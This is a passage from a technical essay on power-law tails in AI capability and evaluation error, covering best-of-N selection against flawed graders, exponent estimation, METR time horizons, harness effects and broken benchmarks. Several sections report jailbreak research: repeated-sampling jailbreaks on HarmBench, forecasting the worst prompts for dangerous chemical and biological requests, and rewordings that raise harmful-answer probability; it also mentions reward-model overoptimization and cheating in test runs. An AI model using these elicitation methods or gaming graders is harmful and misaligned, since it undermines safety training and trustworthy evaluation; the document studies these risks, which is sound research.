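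Zhang and colleagues also tested the Rényi penalty in training. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters against a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model that played no part in training. To create heavy tails, they raised the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a KL penalty and these transformed scores, the stronger model's ratings rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the ratings typically rose and then levelled off.

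The comparison somewhat favors the Rényi penalty because β was 1 in every run. Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so higher orders penalize any given policy at least as much. A KL penalty with a larger β might also have prevented some of the collapse. The experiment still shows how much the scale of a score matters in training. All the transformed scores ranked the answers the same way as the original, so best-of-N would have chosen the same answer with any of them.

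## Telling a power law from other distributions, and the choice of unit

To use these results, a developer needs to know whether capability or error has a power-law tail, and roughly what its exponent is. The tail's form and exponent are hard to learn from data because the evidence is in the largest values, which are few in any sample. For capability, the answer also depends on the unit of measurement.

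### Why a straight line is weak evidence

The traditional check is to plot P(X > x) against x with logarithmic axes. For a power law,

ln P(X > x) = ln C − a ln x,

so the points should fall on a straight line with slope −a. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, show that many other distributions pass this check. They plotted 100 draws from each of a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, using only values above 15, and all three plots looked roughly straight.

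The log-normal is the hardest distribution to tell from a power law because its curve bends so slowly. In one example, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 2, and the slope matches a tail exponent of 0.85 at x = 15, 1.35 at x = 150 and 1.9 at x = 1,500. Only about 8 of 100 draws would exceed 150, so the bend would have to be visible in those 8 points.

Fitting the line by least squares adds further errors. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 values from a distribution with a tail exponent of 1.5. Fitting a line to an ordinary histogram of these values gave an estimate of 0.39, with a reported error of only 0.05. A line through the cumulative plot gave 1.48, but its reported error is also unreliable, because adjacent points share most of their data. The fraction of variance that the line explains, r², is usually high whatever the distribution, so a high value is weak evidence of a power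 law. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also finds that the common graphical methods give biased exponents and that maximum likelihood is more accurate.

### Estimating the exponent

Maximum likelihood picks the exponent that makes the observed values most probable. For n values above a cut-off m, this gives

a = n / [ln(x₁/m) + ln(x₂/m) + … + ln(xₙ/m)],

with a standard error of about a/√n. Statisticians know this as the Hill estimator. (Clauset and colleagues quote the exponent of the density, which is one larger.) It works because ln(x/m) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/a when x follows a power law above m, so the estimate is simply one divided by the average logarithm.

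For the five values 40, 25, 16, 12 and 10, with a cut-off of 8, the ratios to the cut-off are 5, 3.125, 2, 1.5 and 1.25. Their natural logarithms are 1.61, 1.14, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.22, which sum to 4.07. The estimated exponent is therefore 5/4.07, or about 1.23, and its standard error is 1.23/√5, or about 0.55.

Even that standard error is too small for five values. Clauset and colleagues give the exact distribution of the estimate for a cut-off fixed in advance. With n = 5, the estimate is on average 25% too high, and the 95% confidence interval here runs from 0.4 to 2.5. That range includes both distributions with an infinite mean and distributions with a finite variance. The estimate is also sensitive to single values. If the largest had been 80 instead of 40, the estimate would have been 1.05.

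### Testing the fit

The estimator returns an exponent for any data, including normally distributed data, so Clauset and colleagues recommend a three-step procedure.

1. Fit the exponent above every possible cut-off, and keep the cut-off at which the fitted curve is closest to the data. They measure closeness by the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative distributions, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.
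2. Generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted power law, using resampled real data below the cut-off. Refit each one and measure its gap in the same way. If at most 10% of the artificial gaps are larger than the real one, reject the power law.
3. Compare the power law with alternatives such as the log-normal by computing how probable each makes the data. The logarithm of the ratio shows which fits better, and a further test shows whether the difference could be due to chance.

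The third step matters because passing the second only means that a power law is a possible explanation. They applied the procedure to 24 data sets that people had claimed to follow power laws, from city populations to earthquakes. The power law passed the second step in 17 of them. They could rule out the log-normal for only one set, the sizes of web downloads, and there the power law had already failed the second step. The only convincing power law was the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*. For almost a dozen sets, a power law with an exponential cut-off at the top fitted clearly better than a pure one. A similar cut-off seems likely for benchmark errors, since scores have an upper limit.

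*Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) raises a more basic objection to such tests. Most theorems about power laws need only a tail of the form C(x) x^(−a), where C(x) can vary slowly, like a logarithm. This class has infinitely many free parameters, so no hypothesis test can apply to it, though estimates of the exponent can still converge to the right value as the sample grows. So a test can reject a pure power law above some cut-off even when the tail further out has the form the theorems require.

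### A few dozen frontier models

Suppose 12 of 36 frontier models lie above the best cut-off and the estimated tail exponent is 3. The 95% interval then runs from about 1.6 to 4.9. Even if all 36 were above the cut-off, it would run from 2.1 to 4.1. These intervals assume independent draws, but many models are new versions of older ones or share training data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

Clauset and colleagues suggest using at least 50 values to estimate the exponent, which they say makes estimates accurate to about 1%. That accuracy applies to the average over many samples, and an estimate from a single sample of 50 has a standard error of 14% of the tail exponent. They needed about 1,000 values in the tail to locate the cut-off well in a deliberately hard test. With 100 values or fewer, their goodness-of-fit test could not distinguish a power law from a log-normal or even an exponential.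 Two of their real data sets were about the size of a collection of frontier models, with 39 religious denominations and 59 electrical blackouts in the tail. They could not rule out an exponential tail, which is light, for either data set.

Predicting the effect of selection takes even more data, because average capability among the winners depends on whether the exponents of capability and error differ by more than 1. If both exponents are near 3, estimating their difference with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 290 values in each tail.

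The choice between two well-fitting curves matters a great deal beyond the range of the data. The next table compares the log-normal from the example above with the power law that fits it best above the cut-off (a = 1.03). For each, it gives the chance that a value above the cut-off exceeds a given multiple of the cut-off.

| Multiple of the cut-off | Log-normal | Best-fitting power law |
|---|---|---|
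| 10 | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| 100 | 0.20% | 0.88% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 1,200 |

Among 100 values, we would expect 8 beyond the first multiple under the log-normal and 9 under the power law, which is too small a difference to detect. The chances of a value exceeding a thousand times the cut-off differ by a factor of 60 between the two distributions. When tests can't tell the distributions apart, Clauset and colleagues advise looking for a mechanism that favors one of them.

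### Defects too rare to sample

Gui and colleagues prove a general limit that applies to the earlier comparison of two graders by their best-of-32 results. If two graders are equally good except in the top fraction d of scores, they can give different results only when at least one of the N candidates lands in that fraction, which has probability 1 − (1 − d)^N. The winner's average capability therefore differs between the graders by at most this probability times the full range of capability. For d = 0.1%, the limit is 3% of the range at N = 32, 63% at N = 1,000 and 95% at N = 3,000. A defect confined to the top fraction d has little effect on the results until N is close to 1/d.

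No finite sample can therefore show that best-of-N with a given grader will still beat a random pick as N grows without limit. However well it performs up to the largest N tested, another grader could produce results arbitrarily close to those and still do no better than a random pick in the limit.

A similar limit applies to rare errors of any size. Suppose a grader's errors are normal, except that one answer in 100,000 gets an error from a power law. A batch of 1,000 answers contains no power-law error 99% of the time, so these errors change the winner's average capability by at most 1% of the capability range. But if capability is bounded, they still bring the winner's average back to the pool average as the batch grows, as in the earlier example with 1% Student t errors. If the rare errors were half as common, it would take about twice as many answers to notice them.

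A developer who only takes the best of 32 outputs can ignore a defect in the top 0.1%, but training against the grader is riskier because it can make a rare output far more common than best-of-32 selection could.

### One set of models in several units

If Y follows a power law with exponent a above some minimum y₀, then

P(ln(Y/y₀) > t) = P(Y > y₀ e^t) = e^(−at),

so its logarithm is exponential. A heavy tail thus becomes a light one as soon as someone reports the logarithm.

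The same benchmark results can have a power-law tail or not, depending on the unit used to report them. Suppose the accuracies p of a group of models are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Accuracy is bounded, so it has no tail. The odds of a right answer, p/(1 − p), have no upper limit. The chance that they exceed x is 1/(1 + x), which falls off as a power law with exponent 1, so their mean is infinite. The logarithm of the odds has an exponential tail.

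Elo ratings, which come from chess and also rank language models by pairwise comparisons, have the same ambiguity. A 400-point lead means winning odds of 10 to 1, so one can equally describe a player by a strength of 10^(rating/400), and the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. If the top ratings fall off exponentially, so that ratings above any high level exceed it by 100 points on average, the top strengths follow a power law with exponent 1.7.

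### How capability indices get their units

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines about 50 benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

L(k(V − D)),

where V is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, k is how sharply the benchmark separates models, and L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. A computer then finds the values of V, D and k that best fit all the known scores. The zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. GPT-5 scored 2.7 on the original scale and 150 after Epoch AI changed it, which has no effect on the type of tail.

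The choice of link function L affects the tail. The table shows how far a model's capability lies above a benchmark's difficulty under three link functions, scaled to agree at 50% and 75% accuracy.

| Accuracy | Logistic link | Normal link | Cauchy link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 4.2 | 3.4 | 32 |
| 99.9% | 6.3 | 4.6 | 318 |

If accuracies on this benchmark were evenly spread between 0 and 1, capability would have the distribution that defines the link. The logistic and normal links would give it a light tail, and the Cauchy link would give it a power law with exponent 1. Several overlapping benchmarks can help to choose between links, but only if the curve relating accuracy to capability has the same shape on every benchmark, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

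The index is a latent-factor model, which explains many test scores by a few hidden abilities plus error, as psychologists do with IQ tests. The standard linear version uses the correlations between tests, which contain no information about tails, and its usual likelihood assumes that both abilities and errors are normally distributed. Normally distributed capability estimates from such a model are therefore not evidence against a power law.

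Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main factor found by latent-factor models is largely a stand-in for model size rather than a measure of capability, because these models leave size out. Scaling-law models include size or a substitute for it, but they don't account for measurement error and they fit the quirks of particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size influences capabilities, which influence scores with some error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, the combined model predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than the scaling-law approach. *AI Cartography* similarly separates general ability from model size and from the quirks of each benchmark.

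A factor that mostly tracks model size also tracks developers' decisions about which sizes to build, so those decisions affect the tail of its distribution. Benchmark designers influence the tail too, by favoring tests that separate the current models. Estimating how much of a score is error is useful, but it gives only the error's variance, which doesn't show how heavy the error's tail is.

### Whether capability has a natural unit

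Some people who write about AI progress argue that no existing measure has units that each represent the same amount of capability. A score is an imperfect guide to what the test measures, which is itself an imperfect guide to what people care about. Scores can still be used to rank models, so a model that answers 60% of mathematics questions is probably better at mathematics than one that answers 40%, but this doesn't show that it is 50% better.

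METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes a measure that seems to be an exception because its unit, minutes, has a true zero. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR put the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, Opus 4.6 would have added more capability than all earlier AI research combined. The horizon roughly doubles with each increase of 6 percentage points in the plain share of METR's tasks that a model completes. If those shares were close to normally distributed across models, the horizons would be close to log-normal.

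The argument is convincing as a warning against inferring the tail of capability from an index. It has less force when a developer knows what a better model is worth, for example in hours of work saved. V is by definition what the developer wants more of, so it can be measured in units of that payoff. However, the resulting tail describes only that payoff and may not carry over to other uses. In a market where the best product takes most of the sales, small differences in skill can produce a heavy tail in revenue.

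### What survives a change of unit

Any increasing change of unit, such as taking logarithms, keeps the candidates in the same order. The same model therefore ranks first, best-of-N selects the same answer, and the winner is just as likely to be among the most capable 1% of the pool. The winner's median capability is the old median converted to the new unit.

An error that is additive and independent of capability in one unit can depend on capability in another. Suppose a test multiplies true capability V by 0.8 or 1.25, with equal chances. A model with V = 10 then has an error of −2 or +2.5, and one with V = 100 has an error of −20 or +25, so errors grow with capability. In natural logarithms, the error is −0.22 or +0.22 for both models, so it is independent of capability. A theorem that assumes independent errors can therefore apply in one unit but not in another.

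The winners' average capability changes even more. In the earlier example, with exponents of 2.5 for capability and 2 for error, raising the score threshold from 100 to 10,000 raised this average from about 10 times the pool average to about 100 times. If we select the same way but average the logarithm of capability, the pool average is 0.40, and the winners average about 0.82 at a threshold of 100 and 0.49 at 10,000. As the threshold rises further, the winners' average falls back to the pool average of 0.40, which is catastrophic Goodhart.

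Both averages are correct. When capability is measured in logarithms, the capability of exceptional winners grows too slowly to make up for their growing rarity. A developer with no good reason to prefer one unit can instead report how often the winner is among the most capable 1%, which is the same in both units.

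## Evidence for and against power laws in AI capability

Selecting by score is safest when capability has a heavier tail than error. Whether it does depends on what the developer is comparing, which is one model's outputs in best-of-N and different models when choosing from a leaderboard. The best evidence for a power law concerns tasks. However, the difficulty of tasks for a given model can follow a power law even if the quality of its outputs doesn't, and neither distribution shows how much models differ from each other.

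### Tasks that one model attempts many times

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Averaged across a benchmark, however, this chance often falls only as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

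In the simplest case, the success rates of the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Average failure after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

or 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. No single problem behaves like this. A problem with p = 0.5 fails nine times in a row only 0.2% of the time. The average falls slowly because the hardest problems come to make up nearly all the failures. After 99 attempts, problems with a success rate below 3% account for 95% of them.

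A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. In the uniform case,

P(1/p > x) = P(p < 1/x) = 1/x,

so the expected number of attempts has a power-law tail with exponent 1, and its mean across problems is infinite.

Only success rates near zero matter for this result. Suppose their density is close to C p^(b−1) for small p. The chance that 1/p exceeds x is then about (C/b) x^(−b). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives a short derivation of the average failure rate. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk), and substituting z = pk turns the average into

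C k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C Γ(b) k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant for any given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse. Under mild regularity conditions, average failure falls like k^(−b) only if the density of success rates behaves like p^(b−1) near zero. The exponent of the failure curve is therefore also the tail exponent of the expected number of attempts.

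*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the average failure rate after k attempts falls faster than any power law in k if few enough problems have success rates p near zero. Specifically, the density of p near zero must be at most C e^(−c/p^α) for some positive c and α. Difficulty, measured as 1/p, can still be heavy-tailed. If the density is close to that bound, the chance that 1/p exceeds x falls roughly like e^(−c x^α), which is slower than any exponential when α is below 1.

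### What the benchmark data show

Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per problem from Pythia, a family of small open models, on 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. In the other, Hughes and colleagues tried to jailbreak larger models (get past their safety training) with 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench collection, stopping at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

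On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially, as expected. For the averages, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a power law, a·k^(−b), to the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the average failure rate when failures are rare. The table gives some of their exponents and the success rates the fitted curves imply.

| Model | Task | Fitted b | Success, 1 attempt | Success, 10,000 attempts |
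|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | MATH | 0.19 | 0.03% | 26% |
| Pythia 1B | MATH | 0.32 | 0.4% | 74% |
| Pythia 12B | MATH | 0.37 | 1.6% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Jailbreaks | 0.26 | 0.2% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | Jailbreaks | 0.40 | 2.6% | 91% |

These exponents are all far below 1, so the tails are extremely heavy. Halving the fitted quantity takes about 6.5 times as many attempts for the largest Pythia model and 36 times as many for the smallest. Llama 3 8B was an exception, with average failure falling faster than a power law. Every request jailbroke it within the permitted attempts, so it had no group of nearly impossible requests to slow the decline.

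The fitted exponents are less certain than the theorem. The theorem describes what happens once nearly every problem has been solved, but the fitted curve for Pythia 70M still has a failure rate of 74% at 10,000 attempts. Ten thousand attempts are also too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero. If a model can never solve some problems, the average failure rate stops following the power law and levels off at those problems' share of the benchmark.

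Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate b by fitting a distribution to the success rates of single attempts. On synthetic data, the relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the failure curve. But fits of this kind have their own bias. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) drew success rates evenly between 0 and 1, grouped them into bins, and fitted a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves over that range. The fit gave too much weight to rates near zero, which makes difficulty look heavier-tailed than it is.

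The fitted success rate, e^(−a k^(−b)), has the form of the Fréchet distribution, which describes the maximum of many draws from a power law. *DecompRL* (2026) interprets this rate as the share of problems whose expected number of attempts is at most k. It suggests that each problem has several hidden kinds of difficulty, and that the largest one determines how hard the problem is. This would explain the shape of the curve, but other mechanisms would also explain it.

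Schaeffer and colleagues offer two other explanations for the power law. Benchmark designers deliberately choose problems with a wide range of difficulty, and researchers may be more likely to report a curve that follows a power law. The exponent therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the model. If a designer removed every problem that a model solves in fewer than one in a thousand attempts, the power law would disappear even though the model hadn't changed.

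The power law still matters for best-of-N because it determines which problems would gain from more attempts. At N = 10,000, these are mainly problems with success rates around 1 in 10,000, where a typical set of attempts contains one right answer and 9,999 wrong ones. An exact checker will find the right answer, but a reward model has to score it above all the wrong ones, so the benefit from the last gains in coverage depends on the extreme tail of the reward model's errors.

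### Rare behaviors of one model

A single output is often either right or wrong, or harmful or harmless, so it has no tail. But the probability of a harmful output varies across prompts, and the most dangerous prompts are rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment.

For each prompt, they measure p, the probability that the model produces the behavior in question. They convert p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which can take any value, and plot the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above each score. Extreme-value theory suggests that this plot will often be nearly straight at the highest scores. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

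The method implies a power law in −ln p, where p is the probability that a prompt produces the behavior. The probability itself can't follow a power law indefinitely because it can't exceed 1, whereas −ln p shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Suppose the top 1% of prompts each produce the behavior with probability at least 1 in 10,000, and the top 0.1% with probability at least 1 in 1,000. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, the worst of 100,000 prompts will produce the behavior with a probability of about 2%.

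Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. They used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast how two Claude models and their base models would behave on up to 90,000, and compared the results with a log-normal forecast. In most tests, they measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, because it can be computed exactly in a single pass through the model.

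The next table shows the typical factors by which their forecasts missed, calculated from their average logarithmic errors. For the last row, they used 1,000 test prompts and forecast up to 500,000 queries.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a danger threshold | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
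| Chance of at least one harmful output | 20 | 320 |

The typical miss was by a factor of 50, but Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of 10, which suggests that a minority missed by far more. The log-normal forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, so a developer who relied on the log-normal forecast would usually underestimate the danger.

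This comparison is weak evidence against a log-normal tail, because the two forecasts used different data. Jones and colleagues fitted the line only to the top ten prompts but fitted the log-normal to all the test prompts, so ordinary prompts largely determined the log-normal's shape. The tail of a normal distribution is also nearly straight over a short range on this kind of plot. The results support extrapolating from the largest values, but they don't show that the tail follows a power law much further out.

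In a smaller experiment that measured danger more directly, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword specific to the substance. Many of the plots, but not all, were roughly straight at the top. The researchers did not test what happens when the kind of prompt changes between test and deployment, a change that a determined attacker could easily cause.

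Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and study how the model's answers vary at random. They put 313 plainly harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate in the first test but only 64% in the second, so a test with one answer per request couldn't distinguish two models that differ in their rare outputs.

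To avoid drawing 10,000 answers each time, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and corrected for the change. A harmful answer that the alteration made 100 times as likely counts as one hundredth of an answer. The estimates mostly matched those from direct sampling and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

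They also found that rewording a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. Choosing the highest of 25 estimates partly selects for error, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with high estimates produced harmful answers sooner. The estimate of 1 in 8 million is much less certain, because 10,000 direct samples were too few to check it. Variation this large fits a power law, a log-normal and several other distributions.

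A behavior that varies in severity can have its own tail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) estimates how often a response exceeds a given length or degree of repetition. Its method, RARETRAP, repeatedly keeps the prompts with the most severe responses and searches for more prompts whose responses are at least as severe. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts and, after three rounds, a fifth of the prompts produce responses that reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000.

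The results varied considerably with the model and the method of generating prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the probabilities as controlled comparisons, not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in deployment. None of these studies measured how good a model's best answers are. The same methods could estimate how often a model produces an exceptional proof or program, but evidence that harmful behavior is heavy-tailed is not evidence that answer quality is.

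### Arguments about differences between models

The case for a heavy-tailed distribution of capability across models rests mostly on arguments about how capability arises, because there are too few independent models to settle the question by counting how many reach each level.

The most direct argument is that long tasks magnify small differences in reliability. Suppose a task has n steps and a model fails at each step independently with probability ε. Its chance of finishing is (1 − ε)^n, which falls to 50% at about n = 0.69/ε. If the error rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, the length of task the model can finish half the time rises from 69 steps to 693.

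This argument does apply to differences between models, but it gives a power law only if the density of error rates across models behaves like a power of ε near zero, just as the density of success rates must across tasks. If error rates are log-normal, task lengths are too. Ambiguous instructions and unavoidable accidents probably also keep error rates above some minimum, which would limit task length. Models that notice and correct their mistakes don't fit the formula.

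Another argument is that capability is a product of many abilities. The physicist William Shockley proposed in 1957 that a scientist's output is the product of about eight factors, such as finding a good problem and knowing when to write up the result. Someone who is 50% better at all eight would be about 26 times as productive. A product of independent factors tends to be log-normal, so this argument supports a heavy tail but not a power law.

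Multiplicative growth can produce a power law if it stops at random times. Suppose a project's capability grows like e^(gt) until its developer abandons it, which happens at a constant rate d. The chance that the project lasts longer than t is e^(−dt), so the chance that its final capability exceeds v is v^(−d/g). The power law holds only up to the capability that the oldest surviving project has had time to reach.

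Human research output is also very uneven. In 1926, Alfred Lotka counted scientific papers and found that the number of authors with n papers was roughly proportional to 1/n², which corresponds to a tail exponent of about 1. But these counts cover people's whole careers, during which early success brings money, students and co-authors. Competing AI models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they could differ much less.

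One theory of scaling laws assumes that the r-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to r^(−(1+c)), as in Zipf's law for words, and that a model learns the most common skills first. The share of tasks that need a skill the model lacks then falls like n^(−c), where n is the number of skills it has learned. This is a power law across tasks, but predicting the tail across models would also require specifying how many skills different models have learned.

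The economic argument has a similar gap, because a power law in the value of tasks doesn't by itself imply one in the value that models produce. Task values may well follow a power law, since a few inventions are worth far more than the rest. Suppose two models attempt the same million tasks, and one succeeds at 60% and the other at 50%. If success doesn't depend on a task's value and the average value is finite, the first model produces about 20% more value, however skewed the values are. The skew carries over to models only if the most valuable tasks are also ones few models can do.

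### Models released along an exponential trend

A collection of models from different years can look heavy-tailed even without a power law in capability, because capability has grown so quickly. METR (2026) found a steady exponential increase in time horizons, and its January 2026 estimates implied a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023.

Suppose developers release one model a month for five years, the models' horizons double exactly every four months, and the newest model has a horizon of 16 hours. The first model then has a horizon of about two seconds. The next table compares these sixty models with a power law that has exponent 1 and the same number of models above two hours.

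| Horizon above | Models on the trend | Expected under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 12 | 12 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 6 |
| 8 hours | 4 | 3 |
| 16 hours | 0 | 1.5 |
| 32 hours | 0 | 0.75 |

With so few models, nobody could tell the two distributions apart at horizons up to 8 hours. But the trend's distribution stops at the newest model, and the number of models above a threshold falls by four each time the threshold doubles, instead of halving. The Hill estimator would still return an exponent, 1.05 from the ten longest horizons and 0.55 from the twenty longest. This change suggests that the underlying distribution isn't a power law.

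If the developer tests ten times as many models from the same five years, the longest horizon is still 16 hours, but waiting four months doubles it. Under a power law with exponent 1, testing ten times as many models would typically raise the longest horizon tenfold. Predictable progress over time is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer gains by selecting from more models today.

Models released in the same month differ, so the distribution of horizons could have an open tail beyond the newest model on the trend. If horizons within a month were log-normal with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the longest among 10 models would be about 1.7 times the trend value, and the longest among 100 about 2.4 times. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than a power law with a low exponent would give.

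### Time horizons in hours and in doublings

In the sixty-model example, the average horizon is 101 minutes and the median is under 6 minutes. The four newest models account for half of the total. The logarithms of the horizons are evenly spaced, so their average equals their median and there is no skew. METR's trend therefore supports a heavy tail in hours only in the weak sense that exponential growth always produces a few very large values.

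The published estimates also aren't well suited to studying tails. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, doesn't cover every release. Poleg's *The Task Horizon* charts the longest horizon to date across 26 evaluated models, which leaves out any model that didn't set a record. Charting only records is fine for following the frontier, but it removes most of the variation between models released at the same time.

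The test itself has an upper limit. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR combines three sets of software and machine-learning tasks and measures each task's length by how long it takes a person. In a separate analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) counts only about 230 tasks, from one second to over 20 hours, with none longer than 30 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. An open tail among the best models would therefore lie just where the test stops measuring well. (Cheating in some runs is a further source of error.)

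METR also puts the uncertainty in many estimates at about a factor of 2 (one doubling) in each direction. If that is a 95% interval, the error has a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Suppose the errors are independent and log-normal, and the true horizons of models released together are also log-normal with the same standard deviation. A model that measures one doubling above its contemporaries would then be, on average, half a doubling better. Some of the error comes from the choice of tasks and shifts all the models' estimates in the same direction, so comparisons between models may be more accurate than this.

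## Evidence on the tails of evaluation error

A test can give the wrong score for several unrelated reasons. Luck in the choice of questions affects nearly every score, but rarely by much. Cheating and leaked answers affect fewer scores, but can raise them much more.

### Luck in the choice of questions

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a model would get 80% right across all the questions that its designers could have asked. The standard deviation of its score is then

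√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.018,

or 1.8 points. The tail of this error is very light. The chance that the model scores 90% or more is below 1 in 90 million. If a thousand models all had a true accuracy of 80% and independent errors, the top scorer would typically get about 86%.

Shorter tests have larger errors of the same kind. On a 30-question mathematics contest such as AIME, the choice of questions could shift the score of a model with 40% accuracy by about 9 points (one standard deviation). Rerunning the same test doesn't reveal this error. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports scores for fixed models under three random seeds, each averaged over 32 answers per question. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.7 to 1.2 points on AIME and 0.2 to 0.8 points on an 83-question set from AMC, another contest.

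### Prompts and settings

Whoever runs a test chooses the wording of the prompt, the sampling temperature and the hardware, and each of these can change the score. *Dating the Model* (2026) adds that some systems insert the current date into a hidden part of the prompt, so the same model can get a different score on a different day.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimates that differences between questions explained about 80% of the variance in the estimated average score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Prompt wording explained 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

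Other work finds much larger effects. *Brittlebench* (2026), which separates prompt sensitivity from task difficulty, describes the effect of prompts as substantial. Messing also cites a 2024 result in which formatting alone changed accuracy by 76 points. These findings may not conflict with Messing's, because Messing compared only prompts that kept the same answer format and the same type of reasoning. A format that the model can't follow, or that the scoring program can't read, could lower a score far more than ordinary rewording would. If so, prompts usually cause small errors but occasionally very large ones.

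Adding questions doesn't reduce the error from using one particular prompt or grader. In Messing's simulations, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of questions grew, because the intervals shrank and this part of the error did not. In two applications, to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Messing's method estimates variances and assumes normal random effects, so it can show that errors are larger than people think but not whether they are heavy-tailed.

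### One model, two harnesses

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember and do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model under two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

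| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores under the two harnesses differ by 37 points, about twenty times the sampling error of a 500-question test. The lower score is a large underestimate for someone who plans to use Astra with OpenAI's own software, but the Standard harness gives the fair figure for comparing models when they all have the same tools.

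The clear error came from comparing scores across harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, under the Standard harness. That comparison gave a gap of 92 points. When both models used the Standard harness, Astra was still far ahead, but by 55 points. An error of about 37 points would reverse the order of most pairs of competing models.

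### Broken tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. In each, a model has to fix a bug, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description.

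That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed all of these and legitimately solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Most of the room left for improvement was therefore in problems that a good programmer could easily fail.

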